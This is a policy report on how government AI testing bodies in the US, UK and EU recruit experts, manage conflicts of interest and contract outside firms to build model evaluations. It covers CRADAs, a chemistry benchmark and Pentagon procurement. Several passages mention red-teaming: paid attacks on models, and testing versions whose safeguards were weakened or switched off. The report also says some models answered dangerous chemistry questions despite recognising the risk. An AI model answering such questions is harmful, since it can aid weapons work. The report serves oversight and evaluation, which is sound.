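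Selling the shares would let the engineer work on all 24 evaluations. The engineer might not have to sell everything, because federal rules have long exempted holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the matter. Unlike full-time employees, special government employees cannot defer the capital gains tax on the sale. If $300,000 of the value were profit, a part-time expert could owe roughly $56,000 to $71,000 in federal tax in order to do a few months' work. Someone who had left Google within the past year would also need permission to work on its models, even after selling.

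With a waiver, the engineer could keep the shares and work on all 24. The official responsible for the appointment would have to find in writing that the stake was too small to be likely to affect the engineer's work. That would be hard to defend, since $400,000 is about twice the top ordinary federal salary. The standard is easier to meet for part-time members of advisory committees. Their agency has to certify that its need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers*. An adviser with such a waiver can help design a test, but a company that got a bad result would have good reason to object if the adviser had also scored it.

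A blind trust is the least helpful option. The engineer would hand the shares to an independent trustee, who could sell them without asking. But because the engineer knows what went into the trust, the law treats those shares as a conflict until the trustee reports having sold them or their value falls below $1,000. Until then, the engineer can do no more than they could under recusal. A sale by the trustee has the same effect as the engineer selling the shares directly.

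| Remedy | Evaluations open to the engineer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | 16, or 4 if rivals count | Loses the company the engineer knows best |
| Divestment | 24 | Gives up future gains |
| Waiver | 24 | Leaves the financial incentive in place |
| Blind trust | 16 or 4 until the trustee sells, then 24 | Delay and expense |

Selling their shares in AI companies is the best option for experts who will judge particular models. Shares in a private company are harder to deal with, because the company may restrict sales and the exemption for small holdings covers only listed securities. A testing body could let a recruit with private shares build general tests while arranging the sale, as long as the sale has a deadline. It should also settle political objections before asking anyone to sell, since Collin Burns reportedly sold his Anthropic shares and then lost the CAISI directorship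 within days.

Selling stock does not help someone who still works for Google, because the salary and the employer are conflicts in themselves. The America First Policy Institute has proposed a "Tech Force Reserve" of special government employees who would keep their private jobs, with a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon. This conflict is the proposal's weakness. A reservist from Google could help the Pentagon adopt AI tools made by small suppliers, but could not usefully join a center that mostly tests Google and its rivals. A biologist or security researcher from a university would fit such a center much better.

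### Rules for outside fellows and a foundation to pay them

The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, the 2026 U.S. Senate bill that would make the American center permanent, would also set rules for "temporary fellows", defined as fellows, contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Before a fellow began AI work under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", such as setting policy or directing federal staff. The agency would send the certificate to the White House budget office and congressional committees within 30 days.

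A certificate would probably not stop a fellow from running a test. It is less clear whether a fellow could decide that a model was too dangerous to release, so federal employees should sign the center's conclusions. If "the head of the agency" means the Commerce secretary, one busy official could also delay every fellow's start.

The bill's yearly audits would record who pays the fellows, what work they do and which legal power the agency used. But the audits would miss some of the cases that caused the most trouble. The rules would not cover a special government employee like Musk, because special government employees are federal employees. Someone in Buchanan's position would count as a fellow, but the audit would probably name Georgetown as the payer, not the foundation that funds the center. Congress could close that gap by requiring fellows to name any donor that provides a large part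 of their employer's budget.

A different bill, the EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation. According to IFP, which favours the idea, companies and philanthropies could fund large fellowship programs and partnerships through it, including some for CAISSI. The foundation could spend money more flexibly than an agency and begin recruiting before Congress approved a larger budget. The bill is before its second successive Congress and will lapse again if it does not pass by early January 2027.

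The foundation could also let AI companies help pay the people who test their models. The National Institutes of Health already has such a foundation. In 2018 the agency stopped a $100 million trial of moderate drinking that alcohol companies were largely funding through that foundation. An NIH review had found that staff secretly sought the companies' money and that the study's design favoured a finding of benefit. A tester whose fellowship depended on OpenAI would face similar suspicion, even if the work were honest.

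Congress could reduce that risk by barring developers of the models CAISSI tests from paying for its fellows, directly or through a general fund. Philanthropic money would be safer, but the foundation should publish each donor's large holdings in AI companies, since Moskovitz was both a donor and an investor. Developers could still fund shared equipment or prizes, as long as they had no say in how CAISSI used them.

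### What a testing body could borrow

CAISSI can use all three arrangements now. IFP regards IPA assignments as a stopgap that would not be enough even for its "limited" version of the center. IFP is right about headcount, because borrowed people still cost money and leave within four years. But a testing body also needs rare knowledge for short periods, such as a virologist for a week when a new model arrives. CAISSI could sign intermittent agreements with a dozen such experts, check their finances and start any clearances before it needs their help.

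AISI can make similar arrangements through secondments, and the AI Office can do so through its scientific panel and experts on loan from EU governments. In each case, permanent staff should run the test and sign the result. Outside experts with no stake in the company being tested could write questions, look for dangerous answers and challenge the staff's conclusions.

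## Tests built by outside firms: the agreements the testing bodies have used

A testing body can use the work of experts it doesn't employ by asking a firm or nonprofit to build a test and hand it over. Since 2023, Britain's AISI has paid suppliers to build tests, sometimes without competitive bidding. The American center has relied on an agreement under which the government pays its partner nothing, and the EU's AI Office has hired groups of research organisations on three-year contracts. Some of these deals took only days or weeks to sign, but building a good test takes much longer. Many of the people who can build one also work for the companies whose models they would test.

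### How a CRADA works

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, sets the terms for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, such as a company or university. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, the laboratory can contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property, but no money. The partner can contribute all of these and money. The law does not treat a CRADA as a procurement contract, so the laboratory can choose a partner without requesting and scoring bids or waiting for a bid protest to be resolved.

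According to the U.S. Air Force's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, the laboratory picks its partner, though it must try to give others an equal opportunity, and a CRADA takes less time and effort to start than ordinary procurement. An agency head who wants the chance to reject or change the agreement has 30 days to do so. The negotiation before that, when lawyers on both sides settle who will own the results, has no deadline. NIST does not seem to publish how long its agreements take to sign, but two to four months seems plausible. The work typically lasts two years, according to MBDA, the Commerce Department's agency for minority-owned businesses.

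Each side normally keeps the inventions of its own employees. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) explains that the partner gets the first option to license what NIST's staff invent, and that the government can use the partner's inventions for its own purposes without paying. NIST must protect any trade secrets the partner brings, and it can keep the results confidential for up to five years, even from freedom of information requests. Secrecy helps an AI test because public questions tend to end up in the data companies use to train their next models. But it could also hide a result that embarrasses the partner, and after five years few people would care how a 2026 model had performed.

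A CRADA lets a laboratory accept a partner's funds and use them to hire people who do not count towards the agency's staff limits, which could tempt a testing body that is short of money. At IFP's estimate of about $454,000 per employee, $5 million a year from an AI developer would pay for eleven more people at CAISI, equal to a third of the staff its 2026 budget could support. Their jobs would depend on a company they might have to test. NIST requires that a CRADA present no conflict of interest for NIST or its project staff, which ought to rule out such a deal. But the condition covers only NIST's side of the agreement and does not limit what other business the partner may do.

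### Scale AI and the chemistry test

In February 2025 the American center chose Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data to AI developers and helps companies manage their models, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would write tests together and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could have its model tested once and, if it wished, share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. Scale AI said the tests might cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding.

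Leaving developers to share results with governments was a weakness in the plan, because a company would readily send a good result but could withhold a bad one.

The first test to come out of the agreement, on 28 October 2026, covered chemistry, which was not one of the three subjects in the announcement. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Government experts helped set the scope and the categories of questions, and chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions.

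The test, DualChem, has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules, making them and purifying them. An honest researcher might ask any of these questions, but the answers could also help someone do harm. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that more than 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help. With help, they scored about the same as the average model working alone, which suggests that they mostly passed on its answers. Doing well on written questions is still far from making a chemical weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

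The findings on refusals are more useful to a government, because a company can change when its model refuses. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

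Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. That makes the scores more trustworthy, but the company holding the questions mainly sells training data to developers. There is no sign that any questions have leaked. Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the center signed the agreement. Neither Scale nor the center seems to have explained whether the purchase changed the terms. Scale's announcement of DualChem also invites readers to contact its sales team.

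The first test took 20 months to appear, long enough for about 40 to 50 releases at Google's autumn 2026 pace. The CRADA was probably not the main reason for the delay. In the month of the announcement, the center's director was leaving and NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. It is also unclear when work on the chemistry questions began. But Scale was unpaid, so it had less reason to hurry than a paid partner would, and the center had no payments to withhold if Scale was late.

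A slow start also shortens a test's useful life. Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer provide information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks. The best model still misses a third of the questions in DualChem, which leaves some room to measure improvement, but not much for a test in its first weeks.

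Fenkell called the project a possible "blueprint" and told FedScoop that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cared about. At the same speed, building five more tests one after another would take over eight years. Later tests should go faster, and Scale could work on several at once, but each would still need government specialists to define what counts as dangerous. Scale is already extending this approach abroad, and in October 2025 it announced a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Scale AI, 2025).

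### Access agreements with the developers

A testing body also needs models to test, and in the United States it gets them through separate agreements with the developers. In August 2024 the center signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies were to receive suggestions for making their models safer. About three months later the center and AISI published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

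These agreements settle in advance how a company will hand over a model, so that staff can start testing when it arrives. They do not cover buying or building anything.

On 5 May 2026 the center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to follow the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also gave some rare details about the center's work. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which let testers see capabilities that full safeguards might hide. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

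By the afternoon of 11 May the notice had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to the center's general page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Transformer reported in July that the department had never explained the removal.

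The agreements probably survived. Transformer's sources said testing was continuing, and Microsoft's blog post *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* had described the company's agreements with both the American and British bodies. But the public lost one of the few official accounts of how much testing the center does, and a month later the administration also stopped the center from publishing assessments. Governments that want companies to trust access agreements should keep the main terms online, because a company unsure whether an agreement still has political support may be slower to send its next model.

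### Britain's contracts

AISI's predecessor, the 2023 taskforce, started buying outside help almost immediately. *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* named its first partners, including ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trail of Bits, an American cybersecurity firm. After 18 weeks the taskforce had eleven partners, according to OpenMined, which was one of them. The table lists some of the contracts that the taskforce and AISI signed.

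| Supplier | Work | Value | Route | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Tests of hacking ability | £164,700 | Framework | Bids closed 23 July 2023, work began 24 July |
| Trail of Bits | Same | £88,000 | Framework | Bids closed and work began 4 September 2023 |
| Faculty | Safety research | £487,325 | Direct award | Signed and began 5 September 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Same as before | £406,100 | Notices disagree | Signed and began 18 September 2023 |
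| Trail of Bits | Tests of safeguards | £255,600 | Direct award | Began 1 January 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | Attacks on models and defences | almost £460,000 | Not stated | Began 17 September 2024 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | up to £5 million | Approved suppliers compete | Signed 1 July 2025 |
| RAND Europe | Risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | Approved suppliers compete | Bids closed 5 December 2025, work began 5 January 2026 |

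A framework is a list of suppliers that have already agreed general terms with the government, so a department can buy from one directly or after a short competition. In a direct award, the department chooses a supplier without competition and has to give a legal reason.

The overnight start in July 2023 probably overstates how fast the purchase was. DSIT (2023) recorded that bids closed at noon on a Sunday and work began on the Monday. Contracts Finder (2024) lists the closing time for the January 2024 contract as a minute before midnight on New Year's Eve. Officials had presumably agreed the work with Trail of Bits beforehand and filled in the dates to match. The RAND Europe contract is better evidence of how long a competed purchase takes. Contracts Finder (2026) shows 31 days between the bidding deadline and the start of work, over Christmas, and Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* names the winner.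 Drafting the request and collecting bids took time before that, but the whole process was probably much shorter than the several months to a year that a specialised purchase often takes.

The department gave the same reason for both of its September 2023 direct awards. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) says that only Faculty, a London AI consultancy, could supply the services "owing to technical reasons" and refers to a unique capability without describing it. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) makes the same claim for Trail of Bits. But Contracts Finder (2023) recorded a different route for that contract, a purchase from a framework. The two records cannot both be right, and an outsider cannot tell which rules the department followed.

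The claim that only one firm could do the work was more plausible in 2023 than it would be now. In 2025, 18 organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid for AISI's contract on hacking and autonomous behaviour, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%. The field had grown in two years, no doubt partly because governments were paying for tests, but some of the 18 might have bid in 2023 if the department had asked.

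Buying this way is expensive. The first Trail of Bits contract cost £164,700 for four weeks, nearly as much as a year's pay and pension for one of AISI's best-paid research scientists (£174,110). The price was probably worth paying, because a firm sends a team and the taskforce had hardly any scientists of its own in July 2023. A contract that AISI renews every year is harder to defend on those grounds.

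AISI now buys many parts of a test separately. In a tender described in Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, it sought chemistry and biology questions, scoring guides and human expert scores for comparison, much the same components as DualChem. Stotles also lists a £590,500 contract with Hack the Box, a cybersecurity training company, to build simulated computer networks for infrastructure, which an AI agent would try to break into. According to DSIT (2025), another supplier provides volunteers for about 20 studies of how much models help people perform tasks and 20 to 40 studies of how models affect people. AISI has also paid for an outside review of its risk assessment methods.

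Public notices can appear too late to be useful. In October 2025, DSIT published a £2.3 million contract for running AISI's fund for outside evaluations, almost a year after signing it and six months after the work was due to end (DSIT, 2025).

### The concerns about Faculty

Most of the published criticism of these contracts has been about Faculty. Jolly (2025), in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, reported in The Guardian that Faculty resold AI models, notably OpenAI's, and had experience putting AI on military drones. Two months earlier, AISI had given Faculty a contract to survey how people use language models for crime and other undesirable behaviour. The contract called the firm a "significant strategic collaborator" of the AISI team that studies safeguards, according to Rainbow Radio Online (2025), which carried the Guardian's story. The story said that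 Faculty's judgments could therefore influence government policy.

Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reported that Faculty also had at least £26.6 million of other government contracts. Van der Lem of Faculty later told Sifted that many people had treated the Guardian's story "as an advert".

Faculty's drone work has little to do with whether it can test a chatbot, although some people will object to it for other reasons. Reselling OpenAI's models is a more direct conflict of interest. AISI tests those models, and Faculty has a reason to describe them as safe because it earns money when customers choose them. Nobody has shown that this affected Faculty's work. AISI could have reduced the risk by keeping Faculty off any work that compared OpenAI's models with those of its rivals, but it does not seem to have published such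 a condition.

### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office's tender for technical help on AI safety was worth about €9 million in total and had six lots. Five covered particular risks, and the sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents. The Commission opened the tender in 2025, and the winner of the first lot announced that it had won on 3 February 2026, six months before the office gained its enforcement powers.

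That winner is FAR.AI, an American nonprofit founded in 2022 that does AI safety research. FAR.AI (2026) says in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it will spend three years studying whether models could help someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. Three other organisations are subcontractors. The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to decide which scenarios matter and what level of risk is too high, build tests, attack models to find weaknesses, and brief the Commission on new developments. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the lot that covers harmful manipulation.

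If the Commission split the money evenly, each lot would get €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. Six organisations would share the first lot, so the Commission is probably buying the equivalent of a few full-time people. That team should still be useful, because the contract covers several kinds of expertise that the office would struggle to hire at its own salaries. The three-year term also gives the team time to repeat its tests on newer models.

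EU procurement law lets the Commission turn down a bidder whose other interests could harm the work. FAR.AI's announcement mentions no limits on what the partners may do for AI companies, and one partner tests models before release.

### Signing a deal and getting a test

| Arrangement | Time to sign | First public result |
|---|---|---|
| CRADA with Scale | Not published | 20 months after signing |
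| Access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Not published | About 3 months after signing |
| Britain's first contract with Trail of Bits | One day after bids closed | About 10 months after signing |

The three rows are not quite alike. The access agreements produced a result quickly because staff at the two institutes were ready to run tests. The British figure covers the time from July 2023 to May 2024, when UK AISI published its first results, as announced in its *Fourth progress report*. Those results drew on its own staff and several suppliers. By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release, according to its *Third progress report*.

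Building and checking a test took much longer than signing the agreement. Cutting a month from procurement would have brought DualChem out after 19 months instead of 20. Outside firms therefore cannot do much to test a new model during two weeks of access unless they have already finished their tests. A testing body can get results faster if it has a signed agreement with an evaluator who already has a working test and can run it on short notice.

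### The same evaluators, several clients

Few organisations can build these tests, and their work overlaps. SecureBio is part of the AI Office's consortium. For one week in April 2026, a developer also let SecureBio test an unreleased model's knowledge of dangerous biology with the filter on biological content switched off. SecureBio has worked with Scale AI, CAISSI's partner, on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of how much models help people without biology training. Christina Knight, one of the study's co-authors, used to work at the American center and recalled its early days in a Lawfare interview. Pattern Labs, which supplied attacks to AISI, also offered AI labs security for their own work, PublicTechnology reported.

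These overlaps have benefits, because an evaluator who works with developers sees the newest models and learns which safeguards fail. ARC Evals was useful to the British taskforce in 2023 largely because it had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

An evaluator that hopes for more work from OpenAI has a reason to go easy on the company's models when testing them for a government. The American criminal ban on conflicts of interest does not cover the evaluator's employees, because they are not government officials. Evaluators do have reputations to protect, and one that missed an obvious danger would lose clients. That gives some protection against a dishonest report, but less against a tester who stops looking a little early.

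Demand for these people is about to rise. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors could start work before it is settled what they should check.

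If each company took on five technical specialists, the six companies would need 30 people, close to the whole staff that CAISSI's 2026 budget could support. The companies can also pay more than a government. The shortage may be milder, because checking internal controls is similar to work that accounting firms already do, and some audits may involve no model testing. But any audit that includes testing will need specialists from the group that AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office already use.

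A draft bill in the House of Representatives would go further. Transformer reported that the bill would require the leading developers to have a licensed auditor, although they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISSI would license and supervise the auditors. It could then have to decide whether to license Scale while depending on Scale for its chemistry test.

### What to buy and what to keep

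Scale has made the broadest case for outsourcing. In its 2025 announcement it argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and costly and probably still not meet demand. The cost argument is only partly convincing, given what Britain paid for four weeks of work by Trail of Bits. A better argument is that outsourcing provides a wider range of expertise. A staff of 33 cannot include chemists, virologists, hackers and specialists in human experiments, and would not need all of them throughout the year. Contracts also let a testing body pay experts more than the civil service scale allows, and only for as long as the work lasts.

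The main argument for keeping judgment in-house is that a testing body can't tell whether a test is good unless some of its own staff could have built it. AISI's better contracts reflect this. Pattern Labs had to agree its plan with AISI's researchers in the first month and then meet one of them every week. Hack the Box had to make its simulated networks work with Inspect, AISI's own testing software, and prove that every task had a solution, so that AISI could run the tests itself after the contract ended. Fenkell, whose company would gain from more outsourcing, also told FedScoop that the government had to do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

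As with borrowed experts, outsiders can supply questions, simulated networks, volunteers and attacks, while government staff run the tests and write the conclusions. Suppliers should list their AI clients and stay out of scoring those clients' models. The government should keep its own copy of the questions, because it could otherwise lose the test if the supplier loses interest or is sold.

CAISI can sign more CRADAs now, and they suit partners with their own reasons to do the research. They are a poor fit for urgent work because CAISI cannot use them to pay a partner to put its test first. That would require a contract or an other transaction agreement, which allows payment with fewer procurement rules. AISI's lists of approved suppliers are the easiest arrangement for other governments to copy, provided they ask at least a few suppliers to compete. The AI Office already has its evaluators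 under contract, and it could improve most quickly by agreeing with them now on how they will test a model that arrives with only a few days' notice.

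## Other transaction agreements: the Pentagon's faster way to buy

A CRADA lets CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026, work with an outside partner but not pay one. An ordinary contract allows payment, but awarding one competitively commonly takes several months to a year. The Pentagon often uses other transaction agreements instead, which let the government pay a company without following most procurement rules. The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). NIST, CAISSI's parent, has had a similar power since 2022. The Pentagon's experience suggests that these agreements can save months, though fewer than officials hope, and that an agency can easily lose track of what it got for its money.

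### What the agreements are exempt from

The name comes from laws that list contracts, grants and cooperative agreements and then add "other transactions". The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that these agreements are legally binding. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, does not govern them, so officials and the company negotiate price, ownership of inventions and access to records from scratch. The exemption appeals to companies that do not want to build the special accounting system the government requires of many contractors.

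The main law requiring competition for contracts does not apply either. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, still tells officials to use competition as much as they can. A losing company can protest to GAO, but GAO generally considers only whether the agency was allowed to use this kind of agreement.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* sets the conditions for the Pentagon's most common type, which pays for prototypes. A project qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

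- A "nontraditional" contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Nontraditional contractors are, roughly, companies that do not usually work for the Pentagon on its standard terms. They need not be small or new, and GAO lists Microsoft as one. Most organisations that build AI tests and most AI developers would qualify easily.

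A prototype can be a physical object, a process, or a new military use of a commercial product. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the winner completed it successfully, the Pentagon may give that company a much larger production award without a new competition. This gives companies a reason to accept a small first award, and officials don't have to repeat months of work to buy something they already know works.

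The law adds safeguards as the sums grow. Above $100 million, an official must determine in writing that using the power is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, Congress must get 30 days' notice. GAO can normally examine a company's records if its agreement is worth more than $5 million, but the law exempts companies that have not recently accepted a government audit in another agreement, which are often the newcomers the Pentagon most wants to attract.

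### The Defense Innovation Unit

The Pentagon opened the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy commercial technology faster. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes the process. A military office brings the unit a problem, such as detecting interference with GPS signals. The unit's staff, who usually know both the military and the technology industry, check that companies could solve it. They then post a short statement of the problem for about ten days.

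Companies reply with a paper of at most five pages or a deck of at most 15 slides. The unit invites the companies with the best submissions to pitch, asks those that succeed for a full proposal, then negotiates terms and signs. It can choose several companies to try different approaches and add more later. Building the prototype should then take 12 to 24 months.

A short first round makes it cheap for a small company to apply. One project, a communications network in space, drew 132 proposals and led to nine agreements. For the GPS project, a military official told GAO that AI was changing so fast that their team would have struggled to assess the market and choose a supplier without the unit's help. The loose process therefore depends on staff who know the industry well.

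The unit aims to sign within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. GAO found that 85% of its awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 took longer than 90 days, with an average of about 172. GAO's wording leaves unclear whether that average covers every award or only the late ones, in which case the overall average was at most about 160 days. Either way, the average award took about twice as long as planned, not counting time spent defining the problem and advertising it. Officials kept the target but called it an ideal they could not expect to reach soon.

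The table compares these times with those of the contract that AISI asked its approved suppliers to compete for and the Army's 2017 agreement with REAN Cloud, a company that moves software to online servers.

| Purchase | Days from proposals to signing or start | New releases in that time, at one every 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's contract with RAND Europe | 31 | 2.6 |
| Army prototype with REAN Cloud | 62 | 5.2 |
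| Defense Innovation Unit's target | 60–90 | 5–7.5 |
| Defense Innovation Unit's average | 172 | 14.3 |

AISI used a fairly ordinary British procedure and was more than five times as fast as the unit's average. The comparison is not quite fair, because AISI bought about £350,000 of work from suppliers that had already agreed to general terms, while the unit negotiated each award separately and its awards averaged about $3.8 million. But AISI's example suggests that agreeing on terms in advance can save more time than being exempt from the procurement rules.

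The exemption saves some time. Space Force officials told GAO that, for one agreement, they cut two to three months from an expected five-month selection process by replacing the usual written and oral procedures with simpler presentations. The agreement was for software to help run missile-warning satellites.

### How many prototypes the Pentagon went on to use

The unit made 450 prototype awards between 2016 and 2023, worth about $1.7 billion, and 62 of them (14%) led to production. That share understates the unit's success, because some prototypes were unfinished and the unit often paid several companies to attempt the same task. The unit itself reports a success rate of 51%, which is the share of projects that went into production, leaving out those that never finished a prototype.

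Officials consider a rate of about half reasonable, because a unit whose prototypes all succeeded would probably be avoiding risk. Some working prototypes also fail to reach production because the military office that wanted them cannot find long-term funding. Even successful prototypes can take years to reach production. The unit finished two prototypes of a small underwater drone in 2019, and by the end of fiscal 2023 one had led to a Navy production contract.

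A testing body would have an easier time, because it would be its own customer. If CAISI paid for a hacking test that worked, its staff could start using it the next day without persuading another office to adopt it. It would still need money to keep the test up to date.

GAO's main criticism was that the unit could not tell how well it was doing. Three of its five performance goals had no consistent numerical target or deadline. In 2023 it took on a bigger mission, to spread new technology widely through the military, and promised to set measurable goals for that mission by February 2024. It still had none in September 2024. William Russell, the GAO director who oversaw the audit, told DefenseScoop (2025) that the unit "showed it can quickly prototype and deliver innovative commercial technologies" and that goals would help its leaders correct course.

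The unit accepted GAO's recommendations and said in May 2025 that a working group would set targets. GAO lists all six recommendations as open and has posted no update since that month.

### The REAN Cloud protest

The Army's deal with REAN Cloud was one of the unit's quickest, but it ended badly. In January 2017 an accident damaged servers at the military's transport command, which then looked to move its old software to the cloud. On 10 March the unit posted a problem statement that combined the command's needs with those of two other military offices, and received 21 short pitches. The Army signed a prototype agreement with REAN on 23 May, 74 days after the posting.

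The agreement was worth $2.4 million and covered up to six software applications. In August the Army added the transfer of whole groups of connected systems, which raised the value to $9 million. On 1 February 2018, with that extra work still unfinished, it gave REAN a production agreement that any part of the Pentagon could use. The agreement was worth up to $950 million, nearly 400 times the value of the original prototype agreement. Seven weeks earlier, the transport command's own estimate had been about $117 million. When the Army published the award, it left off three zeros, giving the value as $950,000.

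Oracle, a software company that sells cloud services, protested on 20 February. The Pentagon then cut the ceiling to $65 million and limited the agreement to the transport command. GAO decided the case on 31 May, 100 days after the protest. In *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), it ruled against the Army because the prototype agreement had not provided for a production award and REAN had not finished the prototype project. GAO recommended that the Army cancel the deal, which left REAN likely to get nothing, according to FedScoop's *From $1B to nothing*.

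The Army had some good arguments. Oracle had not entered the competition, and the general announcement for the program mentioned "possible follow-on production". The Army also argued that REAN had finished every part of the prototype that the production agreement covered. GAO replied that a vague line in a general announcement was not enough, and that the problem statement had asked for things the command did not need, such as data analysis and mapping services. Oracle could therefore reasonably say that it would have competed if it had known what the Army was buying.

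But GAO rejected Oracle's broader claim that commercial cloud work could not be a prototype. It accepted that moving the command's software was a real trial, partly because neither side could name a Pentagon office that had managed a similar automated move. That part of the decision helps testing bodies, which would often adapt existing commercial products to new uses.

Congress has since made production awards easier. The Pentagon may now make one even if its request for proposals did not mention the possibility, so the Army's first mistake would matter less today. The prototype must still be finished first. For a production award as large as REAN's, a senior official would also have to find it essential to critical national security objectives and tell Congress at the time. The new rules do fairly well at keeping Congress informed, but they do less to help a company that decides not to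 compete because the notice describes the wrong job.

### What the Pentagon knows about its own agreements

The Pentagon has struggled to keep track of these agreements. It does not systematically record which prototypes lead to ordinary production contracts, so every year it asks officials to report them by hand. Officials listed 48 such contracts for fiscal 2023, but GAO found that only seven fit that description. Officials told GAO that they had left a field off the form by mistake and had since restored it.

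About half of the prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and nonprofits that work in a particular field. The organisation that manages each consortium, often a nonprofit, passes requests and money on to the members. This saves the government from looking for suppliers each time, but official records often name only the manager. In an earlier audit, GAO had to use industry data to establish that three consortia received $15.6 billion between 2019 and 2021. GAO later considered its recommendation to track each consortium's money only partly met, and the Pentagon's inspector general found something similar, according to Federal News Network.

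This gap makes it hard to check whether the agreements attract new companies, one of their main purposes. About 94% of the money went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional contractor played a significant part. But that figure counts an agreement in full even if a traditional defence company did much of the work, so the Pentagon does not know how much the nontraditional contractors received. Four traditional companies, including Lockheed Martin, received $8.2 billion directly, 13% of the total.

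Defenders of the agreements can point out that poor records do not make a purchase bad. Pentagon officials told GAO that no kind of agreement guarantees success and that a well-written one can't fix a badly planned purchase. GAO's examples support them. In one, the Army cancelled a new howitzer after its gun could not withstand repeated firing, and GAO blames immature technology more than the type of agreement.

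In 2018 the Pentagon also used one of these agreements to begin work on a new computer system for background checks, which can hold up new government hires. It planned to finish the system in 2019, but the project ran late, and GAO found that the agency in charge had no reliable schedule or cost estimate.

Even so, many officials prefer ordinary contracts once a prototype works. Ten of the 18 weapons programs GAO examined planned to switch to them for production, partly because they let the government see a company's costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. Some officials also cited the availability and experience of their staff. In March 2025 the defense secretary made other transaction agreements the default for buying software, including AI tools, but GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their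 use by December.

### The 2025 awards to AI companies

The largest test of these agreements for AI began in June 2025, when the Pentagon's AI office signed one with OpenAI. In July it announced others with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, so the four together could have cost 80 times CAISSI's annual appropriation. The Pentagon did not have to pay the full amount, and at signing it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI.

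The awards are good evidence that the Pentagon can reach agreements with leading AI developers, some of which had little experience of selling to governments. They are weaker evidence that it can do so quickly. The four announcements came within about a month of one another, but they don't show when officials decided to buy. The companies also had finished models to sell, whereas a testing body often needs something that nobody has built yet.

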